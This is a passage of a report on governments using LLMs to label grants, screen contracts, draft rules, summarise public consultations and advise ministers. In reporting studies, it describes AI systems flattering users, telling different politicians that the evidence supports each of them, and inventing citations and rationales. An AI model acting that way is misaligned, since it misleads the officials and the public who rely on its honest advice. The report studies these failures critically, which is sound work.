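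The ruling covers all of the roughly 1,400 recipients and requires the government to withdraw the termination notices, but it doesn't order immediate payment. The Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, says getting the money may take a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government.

ACLS (2026), a federation of scholarly societies that also sued, says it and its fellow plaintiffs are appealing over the agency's closed offices and programmes, with a hearing set for 29 May 2026. That appeal concerns claims McMahon dismissed earlier, and is separate from any government appeal against the May ruling. A higher court could still disagree about the law, particularly on whether this court had the power to hear the case. It would be less likely to reject the account of how DOGE used the prompt, since the government admitted most of it.

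### Did ChatGPT cause the cancellations?

McMahon's ruling makes the government responsible for ChatGPT's labels. She didn't have to decide whether DOGE would have cancelled the same grants without them.

Some evidence suggests that the labels mattered. Fox applied the prompt to grants that the agency's staff had seen no reason to flag, and said he wanted to find more to terminate. Cavanaugh agreed in testimony that a grant related to DEI couldn't go on the "keep" list. A "Yes" from ChatGPT was therefore enough to end a grant, at least when nobody questioned it, and nobody with the power to save the grant seems to have questioned it.

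But a "No" did little to protect a grant. McDonald's plea to spare projects without a DEI component failed. Another NEH official, Adam Wolfson, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh made clear they were also targeting grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. McDonald understood the aim to be a "clean slate". Cavanaugh had already listed 1,295 grants, close to the final number, before the agency handed over the descriptions that Fox gave to ChatGPT.

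A rough calculation shows how little the label may have changed. If 1,057 of the 1,477 listed grants had a DEI label, the other 420 didn't. Assume that none of the 40 surviving grants had one either, which fits Cavanaugh's testimony:

| | Listed for cancellation | Kept | Share listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as DEI | 1,057 | 0 | 100% |
| Not labelled as DEI | 420 | 40 | 91% |

If DOGE would have listed the labelled grants for cancellation at the same 91% rate without their labels, the labels made the difference for about 90 of them. The real number could be quite different because the two groups covered different subjects, and the projects that survived were mostly archival work such as the papers of George Washington. The 1,057 might also leave out some grants that staff had rated as related to DEI, in which case the second row mixes labelled and unlabelled grants. Still, DOGE listed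 about nine in ten of the grants without a label, so it wasn't relying on the labels very much.

The record suggests that ChatGPT probably determined the outcome for some grants, especially ones that neither the staff nor a keyword search would have picked out. For most grants, it seems to have been more a quick way to produce reasons for a cancellation that DOGE already wanted. Fox described its purpose similarly, saying he used it "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI.

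ChatGPT also saved time, though perhaps not much. Fox's spreadsheet had 1,162 rows, and one person spending two minutes on each description would have finished in about 39 hours. Two officials could have done it in half a week, but they would have had to write the explanations themselves, and they might have found it harder to write that a museum of metalwork was promoting DEI.

### "Munchable" contracts at Veterans Affairs

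The Department of Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the US armed forces, and it buys many services from private companies. In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of a tool built to find contracts the department could do without. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, had built the tool, and ProPublica had obtained his code and the list of contracts the tool had flagged.

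The code passed the first 10,000 characters of each contract, roughly four pages, to an LLM. Long contracts can open with forms and standard clauses, so the model might not receive the part that described the work. The model had to extract basic facts, including the contract's value, and decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel.

Unlike Fox, Lavingia tried to explain his term, "munchable." His prompt told the model to protect direct patient care, such as bedside nursing, and to mark services several steps removed from it as munchable. DEI contracts were also munchable, as was work that the department's employees could easily do.

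This was better than leaving the word undefined, but applying the definition required information that the model didn't have. A contract to maintain a machine describes the contractor's work, but it doesn't normally include whether the hospital employs anyone who could do that work instead, or what happens to patients if the machine breaks. A more capable LLM with the full contract would still have had to guess at both.

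The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. This error was easy to catch, because anyone who sorted the spreadsheet by value would have seen a thousand identical figures in a row. Lavingia acknowledged that the code had made mistakes. He told ProPublica that he would never recommend running it and simply acting on its output, and that he had expected other people to vet the list.

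The department replied that its staff reviewed every contract before cancelling it. If so, the tool selected contracts for review and a person still made each decision. The value of that review depends partly on how long it took. An executive order of 26 February 2025, which McMahon quotes in the humanities case, gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The department has said it holds about 90,000 contracts, so reviewing all of them by the deadline would have meant 3,000 a day. ProPublica reported that staff sometimes had only hours to justify keeping a contract, and Lavingia partly blamed a lack of time for the tool's flaws.

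None of this proves that staff approved cancellations without thinking. A specialist who already knows a contract may need only a few minutes to defend it. But a reviewer who doesn't know the contract, and is given the wrong value for it and a summary of its first four pages, would struggle to find the tool's mistakes even in an afternoon.

The evidence that the tool caused cancellations is weaker than in the humanities case. ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts that the tool had flagged and the department had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The department said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall. If it had picked 600 out of 90,000 at random, about 13 would have been among the 2,000 the tool flagged. Two dozen is more than that, but officials looking for inessential services would probably have chosen some of the same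 contracts without the software. Two dozen is also only the number that reporters could confirm. Learning more would require the department's records of who proposed each cancellation and when.

### Telling the errors apart

When a tool like this produces an absurd result, the fault can lie in the policy goal or the prompt as easily as in the AI model. A better model would not fix a bad goal or a bad prompt.

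| Source of error | Humanities grants | Veterans' contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Ending grants because of their viewpoint | Treating services away from the bedside as expendable |
| Prompt and input | "DEI" undefined, "at all", short descriptions only | First 10,000 characters only, and questions the text couldn't answer |
| Model | Labels that fit no sensible definition, such as the one for Roman law | $34 million for contracts worth far less |

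In some cases, it is hard to tell whether ChatGPT or the prompt was at fault. The "Yes" label for the whaling museum looks like a silly mistake, but it is arguably correct, because the museum had described its plans as inclusive and the poorly worded prompt asked whether the project related to DEI at all.

An office can separate these errors with fairly cheap tests. It can run the same documents through the same model with two or three definitions of the key word. If many labels change, the result depends heavily on the prompt. It can then ask experts to label a random sample of documents using one definition, without seeing the model's answers. Where the experts and the model disagree, the model may be at fault, though experts sometimes disagree with each other. The office can also give the model full documents instead of extracts to see how much the missing text mattered. Neither DOGE project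 is known to have done any of this before officials used the output.

These tests can't show whether the policy goal was good. The Colfax documentary was about violence against Black Americans, and ChatGPT described it accurately. If Fox had written a careful definition that covered any project about a racial minority, and the model had applied it perfectly, the whaling museum and the Roman laws would not have been labelled, and DOGE would have picked out projects by race more accurately. McMahon held that the free-speech violation did not depend on whether the labels were coherent, because DOGE was trying to single out disfavoured ideas either way.

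## First drafts and summaries in policy work

Drafts and summaries are harder to check than labels, because their worst fault may be something they leave out. An official who doubts a label can read the document and see whether it fits. When an LLM writes the first version of a policy paper, the person who edits it inherits its list of options, its order and its wording.

### What the editor inherits

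Suppose a transport official asks an LLM for a paper on preventing deaths at rural level crossings. The draft lists flashing lights, barriers or a public awareness campaign. She corrects a cost figure, tightens the prose and sends it to the minister. The draft leaves out closing the least-used crossings and slowing the trains, so nobody considers either. She might have thought of both if she had written the first draft herself.

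Order and wording also matter. If a draft on rail crossings puts barriers first and gives them the most space, the other options read like alternatives to barriers. "The burden on rail operators" and "the price of a safe crossing" can describe the same sum of money, so an editor checking facts has no reason to change one to the other.

Psychologists call the pull of a starting point "anchoring". In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. A competent draft is a much better guide than a random number, so an editor can reasonably give it some weight. But she may give the same weight to parts she never examined.

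Reviewers catch false statements more easily than omissions, because a false statement is on the page and can be looked up. If a draft has ten false statements and ten missing considerations, and a reviewer catches nine of the false statements but only two of the omissions, the final version has one false statement and eight gaps. It will look excellent to anyone who only spot-checks its facts.

Some gaps in a model's draft are predictable because whatever is absent from its training data is largely absent from its output, as Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) point out in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*. They recommend asking at each stage which people or ideas the model has probably under-represented, then looking for them in other sources. Editing the draft or reading it more carefully is no substitute for this search.

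Other gaps occur when a model fails to recognise what is important. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) used language models to track families' progress from case notes at a Canadian child welfare agency. The tools could help show whether a family was meeting the goals in its plan, but they missed developments that took a social worker's judgment to see, which is where staff would most have wanted help.

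The office can also make it harder to depart from the draft. In 2025 DOGE pitched a tool called SweetREX to the US housing department. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, it would read every housing regulation and recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting it. Staff would make the final decision, but the instructions treated the proposed deletions as "the default case", and staff who disagreed were asked to write their reasons in a spreadsheet. As with Kentucky's bail recommendations, people had to explain their decision only if they disagreed. It isn't clear whether the department has changed any rule because of the tool.

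### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

Experiments on people writing with a biased assistant give some reason to doubt that an editor would notice a slant and correct it.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested text as they typed. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for one side. People with the assistant were roughly twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. Their stated opinions had also shifted toward that side in a survey they took afterwards without the assistant, which suggests that they didn't accept its suggestions only because doing so was easier than writing their own sentences.

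The earlier study used GPT-3, now an old model, and covered only one topic. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), a follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people on topics including standardised testing, the death penalty and fracking. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants didn't notice the bias or its effect on them.

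The follow-up also tested whether people were only learning new arguments. Participants who read similar suggestions as ordinary text changed their views less than those who received them while writing. This may be because people partly persuade themselves when they build an argument, even with help. If so, editing a draft could influence an official more than reading the same material in a report.

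The researchers told some participants before the task that the assistant was biased and told others afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. A banner saying that AI output may be biased is therefore weak protection, though it is so easy to add that an office may as well have one.

A model can have a slant even if nobody instructs it to take sides. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha compared Indian and American participants writing about cultural topics with and without an ordinary AI assistant. The assistant's suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more American in style.

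None of these experiments measures what happens in a ministry. Participants wrote short texts on subjects outside their jobs and answered attitude surveys soon afterwards. A rail safety specialist with 20 years' experience should be harder to sway, and her colleagues will also read her paper. But the assistants in these studies offered only a phrase or about a sentence at a time, whereas an official who asks for a complete draft also gets its structure from the model.

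### Thirty days from idea to draft rule

The US Department of Transportation sets safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. In January 2026, ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, that the department planned to use its version of Gemini, Google's LLM, to write regulations.

More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration in December. One recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed some keywords and got back something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a rule it intends to make. One employee recalled that the draft seemed to lack the text of the regulation.

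At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews important rules. That work can currently take months or years. The officials' main reason was speed, and Zerzan acknowledged the trade-off with quality. He said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone," according to the meeting notes.

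Staff objected that rulemaking takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes, the existing regulations and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. The presenter seemed unconcerned about invented facts, since staff would catch them. One employee concluded that their job would be to proofread the machine's output. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

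The 80–90% figure comes from one person's memory of a sales pitch, and ProPublica cites no measurement behind it. Even if it is right, it isn't enough to meet the department's 30-day target. Suppose a rule needs 12 months of work, three of them spent writing. If Gemini does 85% of the writing, it saves about two and a half months, and the rule still takes more than nine. To meet the target, the department would also have to cut most of the research, cost estimates and legal analysis. An official with a month to deliver will be tempted to use the draft in place of that work.

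The department is also losing the people who would check the drafts. According to federal data cited by ProPublica, its workforce of 57,000 had shrunk by almost 4,000 since Trump's return to office, and the department had lost more than 100 lawyers. Having fewer staff makes a drafting tool more attractive and its mistakes harder to catch.

### What has emerged since January

ProPublica's source said that the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. The article doesn't identify the rule, so outsiders can't see what staff changed in the draft.

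The plan may also be less advanced than Zerzan suggested. He called the department the "point of the spear" for the whole government, but two senior technology officials in the administration were sceptical, and one called it "very much a marketing thing". DOGE had earlier proposed eliminating half of all federal regulations, with AI doing much of the drafting. According to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's website, written after ProPublica's report, the expected surge of rules had not arrived.

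The department's written policy is more cautious than its general counsel. When staff use AI for a final action document, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires "a qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate the results. The policy doesn't define what counts as validation. Its header is dated 26 August 2026, but its effective date is "JULY XX", so it's unclear when it took effect.

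The same policy says the department will automatically delete prompts and outputs after seven days, and that staff must first move any official records into a proper filing system. But the comment period on a proposed rule normally lasts weeks, and a lawsuit may follow much later. Unless someone decided within a week that the prompt was a record, a court could no longer compare what the official asked for with what Gemini wrote. In the humanities grants case, the prompt was among the most revealing documents.

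### The reasons a court will read

US agencies can't simply announce a rule. They usually have to publish a proposal, let the public comment, respond to the significant comments and explain the final decision. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court listed four ways for an agency to fail that test, and a generated draft could lead it into any of them:

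| An agency fails if it | How a generated draft could contribute |
|---|---|
| relies on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider | The LLM borrows a consideration from a similar rule under a different statute |
| entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem | The draft omits it and no editor notices |
| gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence | The LLM invents a study, or misreports a real one |
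| is too implausible to be a difference of view or the product of expertise | Staff approve fluent text that no specialist has examined |

Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* applies this test to the department's plan and argues that AI-generated rules may be especially prone to such errors. That's plausible, though nobody has compared how often courts reject rules drafted with and without AI.

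The preamble of a regulatory document is where an agency sets out its reasons and answers objections, and it's much of what a judge will read. The presenter in December reportedly dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad" that Gemini could easily produce. Some of it is surely boilerplate, but the rest has to show that the agency thought about the problem.

Courts also expect officials to give their real reasons. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the US census because the government's stated reason appeared contrived. An LLM makes it easier for officials to produce such reasons after they have decided. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, quotes the administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling on this danger: "If you skip the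 writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

In June 2026 the US health department published notices with new criteria for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the criteria in August. According to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies*, he wrote that the notices cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Two of seven cited articles seemed to be entirely made up.

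Cooper suspected AI but didn't establish that anyone had used it, and people have been misquoting studies for a long time. The documents were grant notices rather than regulations, but the same legal test applies to both. In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), he also found the new policy likely unlawful for other reasons, including vague terms such as "DEI" that the department never defined, so correcting the citations would not have been enough.

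False citations are easier to catch than omissions. A clerk can discover in five minutes that an article doesn't exist. But if the notices had cited seven real studies and left out an eighth that found the opposite, a clerk checking the citations would have found nothing wrong.

### How a tool turns replies into themes

LLMs also summarise what the public tells a government about its plans. Britain's Incubator for AI, a team inside government, built a tool called Consult to summarise responses to public consultations, which often include open questions.

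For each question, Consult uses an LLM to read the replies in batches and propose a list of themes for each batch. The LLM then merges overlapping themes and rewrites them into a shorter list, which officials can edit. Finally, it assigns each reply to one or more themes. Officials can see how many replies fall under each theme and read them.

The first live trial, in 2025, covered more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish Government consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The Incubator reported that the tool and human reviewers mostly assigned replies to the same themes, and that the differences barely affected which themes were most common. Later that year the British government reported using the tool on over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking it.

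If the experts spent 22 hours checking in total, they had less than two seconds per response, so they can't have read them all. They presumably checked the themes and a sample, which is sensible for common views but works badly for rare ones. If three replies out of 2,000 raise a particular problem, a random sample of 200 has only a 27% chance of including any of them.

High overall agreement gives little reassurance about those three replies. A common measure for tools like this is the F1 score:

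F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missed)

where "correct" is the number of replies the tool rightly assigns to a theme, "wrong" is the number it assigns by mistake, and "missed" is the number it should have assigned but didn't. The score runs from 0 to 1. Here is an invented consultation with one popular theme and one rare one:

| | Replies raising it | Correct | Wrong | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
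| Popular theme | 800 | 760 | 40 | 40 | 0.95 |
| Rare theme | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.33 |
| Both together | 810 | 762 | 40 | 48 | 0.95 |

The tool misses eight of the ten replies on the rare theme, but the combined score, rounded to two decimal places, is the same as the score for the popular theme alone. Evaluators can show these misses by reporting a separate score for each theme.

A separate score still won't reveal a theme that is missing from the list. Suppose three nurses warn that a badly worded licensing rule would stop them treating patients with facial paralysis. The tool might merge their warning into a broader theme, "concerns about access to treatment". It would then assign all three replies to that theme, and a reviewer would agree each time. To catch this, some analysts need to read a set of replies and write their own list of themes before they see the tool's. Analysts who start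 from the tool's labels are also likely to anchor on them, which would make the agreement between analysts look better than it should.

### Counting opinions, missing objections

The harm from losing a reply depends on the purpose of the consultation. If a ministry wants to know what worries people most, an error affecting three replies hardly matters. But in US rulemaking, one well-founded objection can matter more than ten thousand identical letters, because an agency that ignores a significant comment may lose in court.

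SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report, describes how two US agencies use AI to process public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Transportation Department uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. A trucking firm might support a rule on driver fatigue but point out that its table of permitted hours contradicts itself. "Supports" would be the right label, but staff who read only the labels would miss the contradiction.

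In a presentation making the case for SweetREX, DOGE estimated that the tool would cut the time needed to review more than 100,000 comments from about 36 hours to 2.4, according to FedScoop. But 36 hours for 100,000 comments is 1.3 seconds each, which is faster than any lawyer can read. Either DOGE assumed that staff already skipped or grouped most of the comments, or someone made up the estimate. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions about comment review were "wildly incorrect".

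Ascher's essay argues that agencies should avoid using an LLM where checking the output would take about as much work as doing the task themselves. A lawyer can easily check whether a draft rule is consistent with one court case, but checking a claim that it is consistent with every relevant precedent means redoing the research. Ascher isn't sure whether comment summaries are easy enough to check. He suggests running the tool on comments from past rulemakings and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis, or checking its summaries against comments that staff independently consider significant.

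### When the tools are worth having

The strongest argument for these tools is that, without them, staff often wouldn't read every reply carefully anyway. An office with 50,000 replies and four analysts may read a sample, pay a contractor or search for keywords. Tired analysts apply categories inconsistently, and two analysts often disagree about the same reply. An LLM that processes every reply could identify objections that staff would never have reached. Staff might have missed the nurses' warning even without the tool.

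The benefits for drafting are clearest when the official already knows the subject. She can ask for a plainer version of a paragraph, a list of objections or the best case for an option she has rejected, and quickly judge the answer. A panel of the National Academy of Public Administration adds that tagging rules by meaning with software could help officials find duplication and help the public find the parts that affect them. Those uses direct people to existing text, which they can then read.

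Skerry (2026) sets out the view of the advocacy group Public Citizen that the federal government should not use AI in rulemaking at all. This would leave only the invisible omissions that people make. But it would also rule out using an LLM to search for weaknesses in a draft that staff wrote themselves, where anything the LLM missed would leave the draft no worse.

Ascher recommends that staff use LLMs much as they use junior colleagues, and that an agency generate only as much text as its people can properly review. He thinks plans to automate most of a rulemaking task, including the Transportation Department's, deserve extreme scepticism. He also wants reviewers to see the prompts behind a draft, so they can tell whether someone asked for a balanced analysis or a justification. The Transportation Department could do that within its seven-day limit only if the review starts quickly.

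He also suggests asking the same question several times with slightly different instructions, because disagreement between the answers can reveal uncertainty. This takes little effort and is worth doing. It works less well for finding omissions, since all the answers may leave out the same thing. To find those, the official in the level-crossing example would do better to write down her own options before she opens the draft, and to call someone who drives across the tracks every day.

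## Advice to ministers, legislators and boards

Officials who ask an LLM for a policy paper often say who it is for. Some guidance for civil servants recommends this, because context should make the answer more useful. But the LLM can then give different advice on the same question depending on who appears to be asking, and the minister who reads the paper doesn't see the prompt.

### One question, two politicians

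Marsh tested how this kind of context affects an answer. In one test, the prompt came from a policy analyst preparing for a German parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. Two politicians' offices had emailed the analyst for help with their testimony. The LLM had to draft both replies and state in each whether the evidence better supported strong regulation or caution about it.

The LLM told the office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, that strong regulation was better supported, and the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU, that caution was. It gave both answers with medium confidence. Both emails to the LLM included a request for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty, but this did not prevent it from giving the two offices different conclusions.

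Marsh attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails differed in other ways too. Esken's office said it favoured strong rules because it feared that a few firms would dominate the market. Merz's office said it worried about the cost of compliance. The prompt also told the LLM to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. Separating the name from the opinion would take two more emails:

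| | From Esken's office | From Merz's office |
|---|---|---|
| Favours strong regulation | Marsh's first email | Not tested |
| Worries about regulation | Not tested | Marsh's second email |

If the answer changed along a row, the cause would be the name, and if it changed down a column, the cause would be the stated opinion. This matters because an official can easily delete a name but may find it hard to ask about a policy without revealing what the minister thinks of it. In either case, two politicians could arrive at the same hearing, each having been told that the evidence is on their side.

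In a second test, Marsh asked LLMs to rate, from 0 to 1, the strength of a paragraph arguing for nuclear power, and changed only the organisation named as its source. The paragraph scored 0.78 when attributed to the KOF Swiss Economic Institute, a university research centre, and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation. The LLM's explanation for the lower score was that the foundation has consistently opposed nuclear power and was unlikely to hold this view.

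Marsh calls this "coherence bias". Many people would draw the opposite conclusion, since an argument that persuades an opponent may be unusually good. The LLM had some reason to suspect that the quotation was misattributed, but its rating was supposed to measure the argument, whoever wrote it. The user hadn't expressed a view, so this isn't sycophancy, but it could still mislead a minister, who might skip a concession from the other side because of its low score.

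These were small tests, and Marsh reports that similar changes sometimes made no difference. In some cases, the chatbot pointed out that the prompt was asking it to support a presumption. An LLM's answers also vary between runs, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.58 isn't a precise estimate.

### Sycophantic advice that drew people together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that advice leaning towards the user's opinion had the reverse of the effect most researchers predicted. Of the 249 researchers they asked, 82% expected such advice to push people further in the direction they already favoured.

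About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30. They chose how much to invest in a fund, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation. Most of the decisions involved real money. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions straight away and others after chatting for about three minutes with an LLM, whose default opening message included their leaning.

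The chatbot was sycophantic by any reasonable measure. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. To see what this did to decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann calculated

change in polarisation = b_up − b_down

where b_up is the effect of the chat on people who were leaning towards the higher option (giving more, say), and b_down is its effect on people leaning towards the lower one. A positive result means that the chat pushed the two groups apart. The study measures effects in standard deviations, which express them relative to how much people's choices normally vary.

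| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments supporting the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Effect on people leaning up | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Effect on people leaning down | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Change in polarisation | −0.216 | −0.033 |

Without a chat, the two groups' choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. The more sycophantic one made no significant difference. Its system prompt differed only in encouraging it to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. That addition removed most of the moderating effect, and a supplier or a private office could easily add a similar instruction.

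The size of the effect depends somewhat on three of the 30 tasks, which offered only two options. If nearly everyone who leans towards an option goes on to choose it, almost any disturbance will shrink the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' certainty about those choices instead of the choices themselves, the estimate fell from about 0.21 to 0.13. The chatbot still moderated decisions, but by less than the headline figure.

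### Why biased advice need not bias the choice

Suppose a minister is inclined to close a rural railway line and has thought of four reasons to close it and one to keep it. An LLM gives her three arguments for closing it and two for keeping it. She had already thought of all three arguments for closing but neither of the others, so although the LLM is biased towards her view, everything she learns from it counts against her plan.

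Conlon and Schwardmann think something like this happened in their experiment. People's errors on tasks with a correct answer were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the ordinary chatbot, which suggests that they learned something useful. The more sycophantic chatbot moderated people's choices less, which is evidence against the explanation that they noticed the flattery and recoiled from it. Extra time to think doesn't explain the result well either, because the effect depended on what the chatbot said.

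Another possible reason is that a little praise makes people more willing to listen to an objection. People may also give little weight to a chatbot's approval, as an employer does to good grades from a school where everyone gets them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does show that the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did. An office worried about sycophancy should therefore focus less on the compliments and check whether the LLM has raised the main objections.

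The more sycophantic chatbot made people surer of their decisions than the ordinary one did. It also seemed to reduce their errors by less, though this difference wasn't always statistically significant. If a minister comes away from a chat more certain but hardly better informed, her officials will find it harder to correct her.

### Would an LLM make you more generous?

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

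The average donation was £25.80 after advice from the LLM, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice. The differences weren't statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out an effect. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the LLM's effect of about £10 less to £1 more than with no advice. A £10 drop would be a third of the average donation with no advice, so a much larger study might find that the LLM made people less generous.

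When advisers suggested an amount, the LLM's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' averaged £35.90. But when the researchers asked the LLM to make the donation decision itself, without a conversation, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it seems to have adapted to the person it was advising. A government that vets an LLM by asking it policy questions in isolation may therefore learn little about the advice its ministers will get.

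Participants were also poor at spotting the problem. The LLM affirmed what they were inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants noticed that it was more agreeable but still rated it as much more trustworthy. The more an adviser agreed with them, whether human or LLM, the less manipulative they thought it was.

### From participants to ministers

It's hard to know how far these findings apply in a minister's office. Participants in both experiments talked to the LLM themselves, so they knew what they had told it and could discount its agreement. A minister often reads an answer to a question that somebody else typed. If she reads in a briefing that the evidence supports her policy, she can't tell from the text whether the prompt mentioned her support for it.

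A minister's staff may also be trying to please her. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, people had one conversation about each decision, but an adviser can ask the same question until he gets the answer he wants. Suppose an LLM supports the minister's plan in 30% of runs. If the adviser asks five times and the answers are independent, he has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one supportive answer, which he can show her without mentioning the others.

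Expertise could increase or reduce the benefit of consulting an LLM. A minister who has spent ten years on pensions will recognise a bad argument about them, but she has also heard most of the good objections, so she would get fewer new ones from an LLM. If participants moderated their choices because they heard new objections, she may benefit less. A minister who took over the pensions department last week is probably more like the participants.

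Each conversation also lasted only a few minutes, and people were mostly choosing for themselves or for one other person. The experiments don't show what happens to someone who tries out ideas on the same chatbot every day for a year. Making people's views more alike doesn't always improve a decision either, since the minister with the unusual view is sometimes right. The studies of biased writing assistants found that people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, but those assistants argued for a fixed side, unlike a sycophantic chatbot, which agrees with the user. An office that uses an LLM both to write and to advise could have both problems.

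### Guessing why someone proposed a bill

Legislators vote on many bills they had no part in writing, and an LLM could explain the reasons for those bills. This can be tested in Romania, where bills come with an official memorandum of reasons. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six LLMs a description of the legal changes in each of 15 bills and asked for the most likely memorandum. Another LLM compared the results with the real memoranda on a scale from 1 to 5.

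The three best models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged just over 4.6. Three versions of Meta's Llama scored between 3.75 and 4. All of them did better on routine bills, such as those implementing EU directives, which averaged 4.53 across the six models. A bill to set aside money for a particular religious institution averaged 3.93. For bills with unusual political origins, the models tended to invent plausible general reasons. A legislator who relied on such an answer might prepare to debate an argument that the bill's sponsors never made.

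Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but only 4.09 for factual accuracy, because it sometimes supported those arguments with wrong dates or legal articles that didn't exist. If a memorandum has the right structure and the right sort of argument, a busy aide may not check the article numbers.

The scores probably overstate how well the models did, because the judging LLM never gave less than 3 and tended to favour longer answers. Fifteen bills are also too few to show much about legislation in general. Official memoranda are an odd benchmark for an adviser. They contain the reasons that a bill's sponsors chose to publish, so a model could lose marks for pointing out a weak reason or a hidden motive.

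Lucau and Voicu conclude that a model's ignorance of local politics is a bigger risk to legislators than a stable ideological bias. Their evidence of ignorance is reasonable, but they didn't score the models' answers for political slant, so they can't say which risk is bigger.

### Escalation and intervention

Foreign policy advice may depend on which model a ministry uses. The Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark (2025), by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI, tested seven LLMs on 400 scenarios written by experts. The scenarios covered military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances.

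Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 model recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. This resembles Marsh's tests, but with the names of countries instead of politicians.

If two models recommend different responses to the same crisis, a ministry that picks one for its price or data security is also picking how cautious its advice will be, perhaps without realising it. More escalation isn't always a mistake, since a state that never responds to threats may invite more of them.

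Newer models have replaced all seven, so the ranking is of little use to anyone choosing a model today. Another reason for caution is that the LLM studied by Maier and colleagues gave away everything when asked in isolation but suggested giving far less in conversation. A model that recommends restraint in a benchmark might likewise become more aggressive when advising a hawkish defence minister. A better test would have the same model advise users who start out with different views.

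### One or two hours a day

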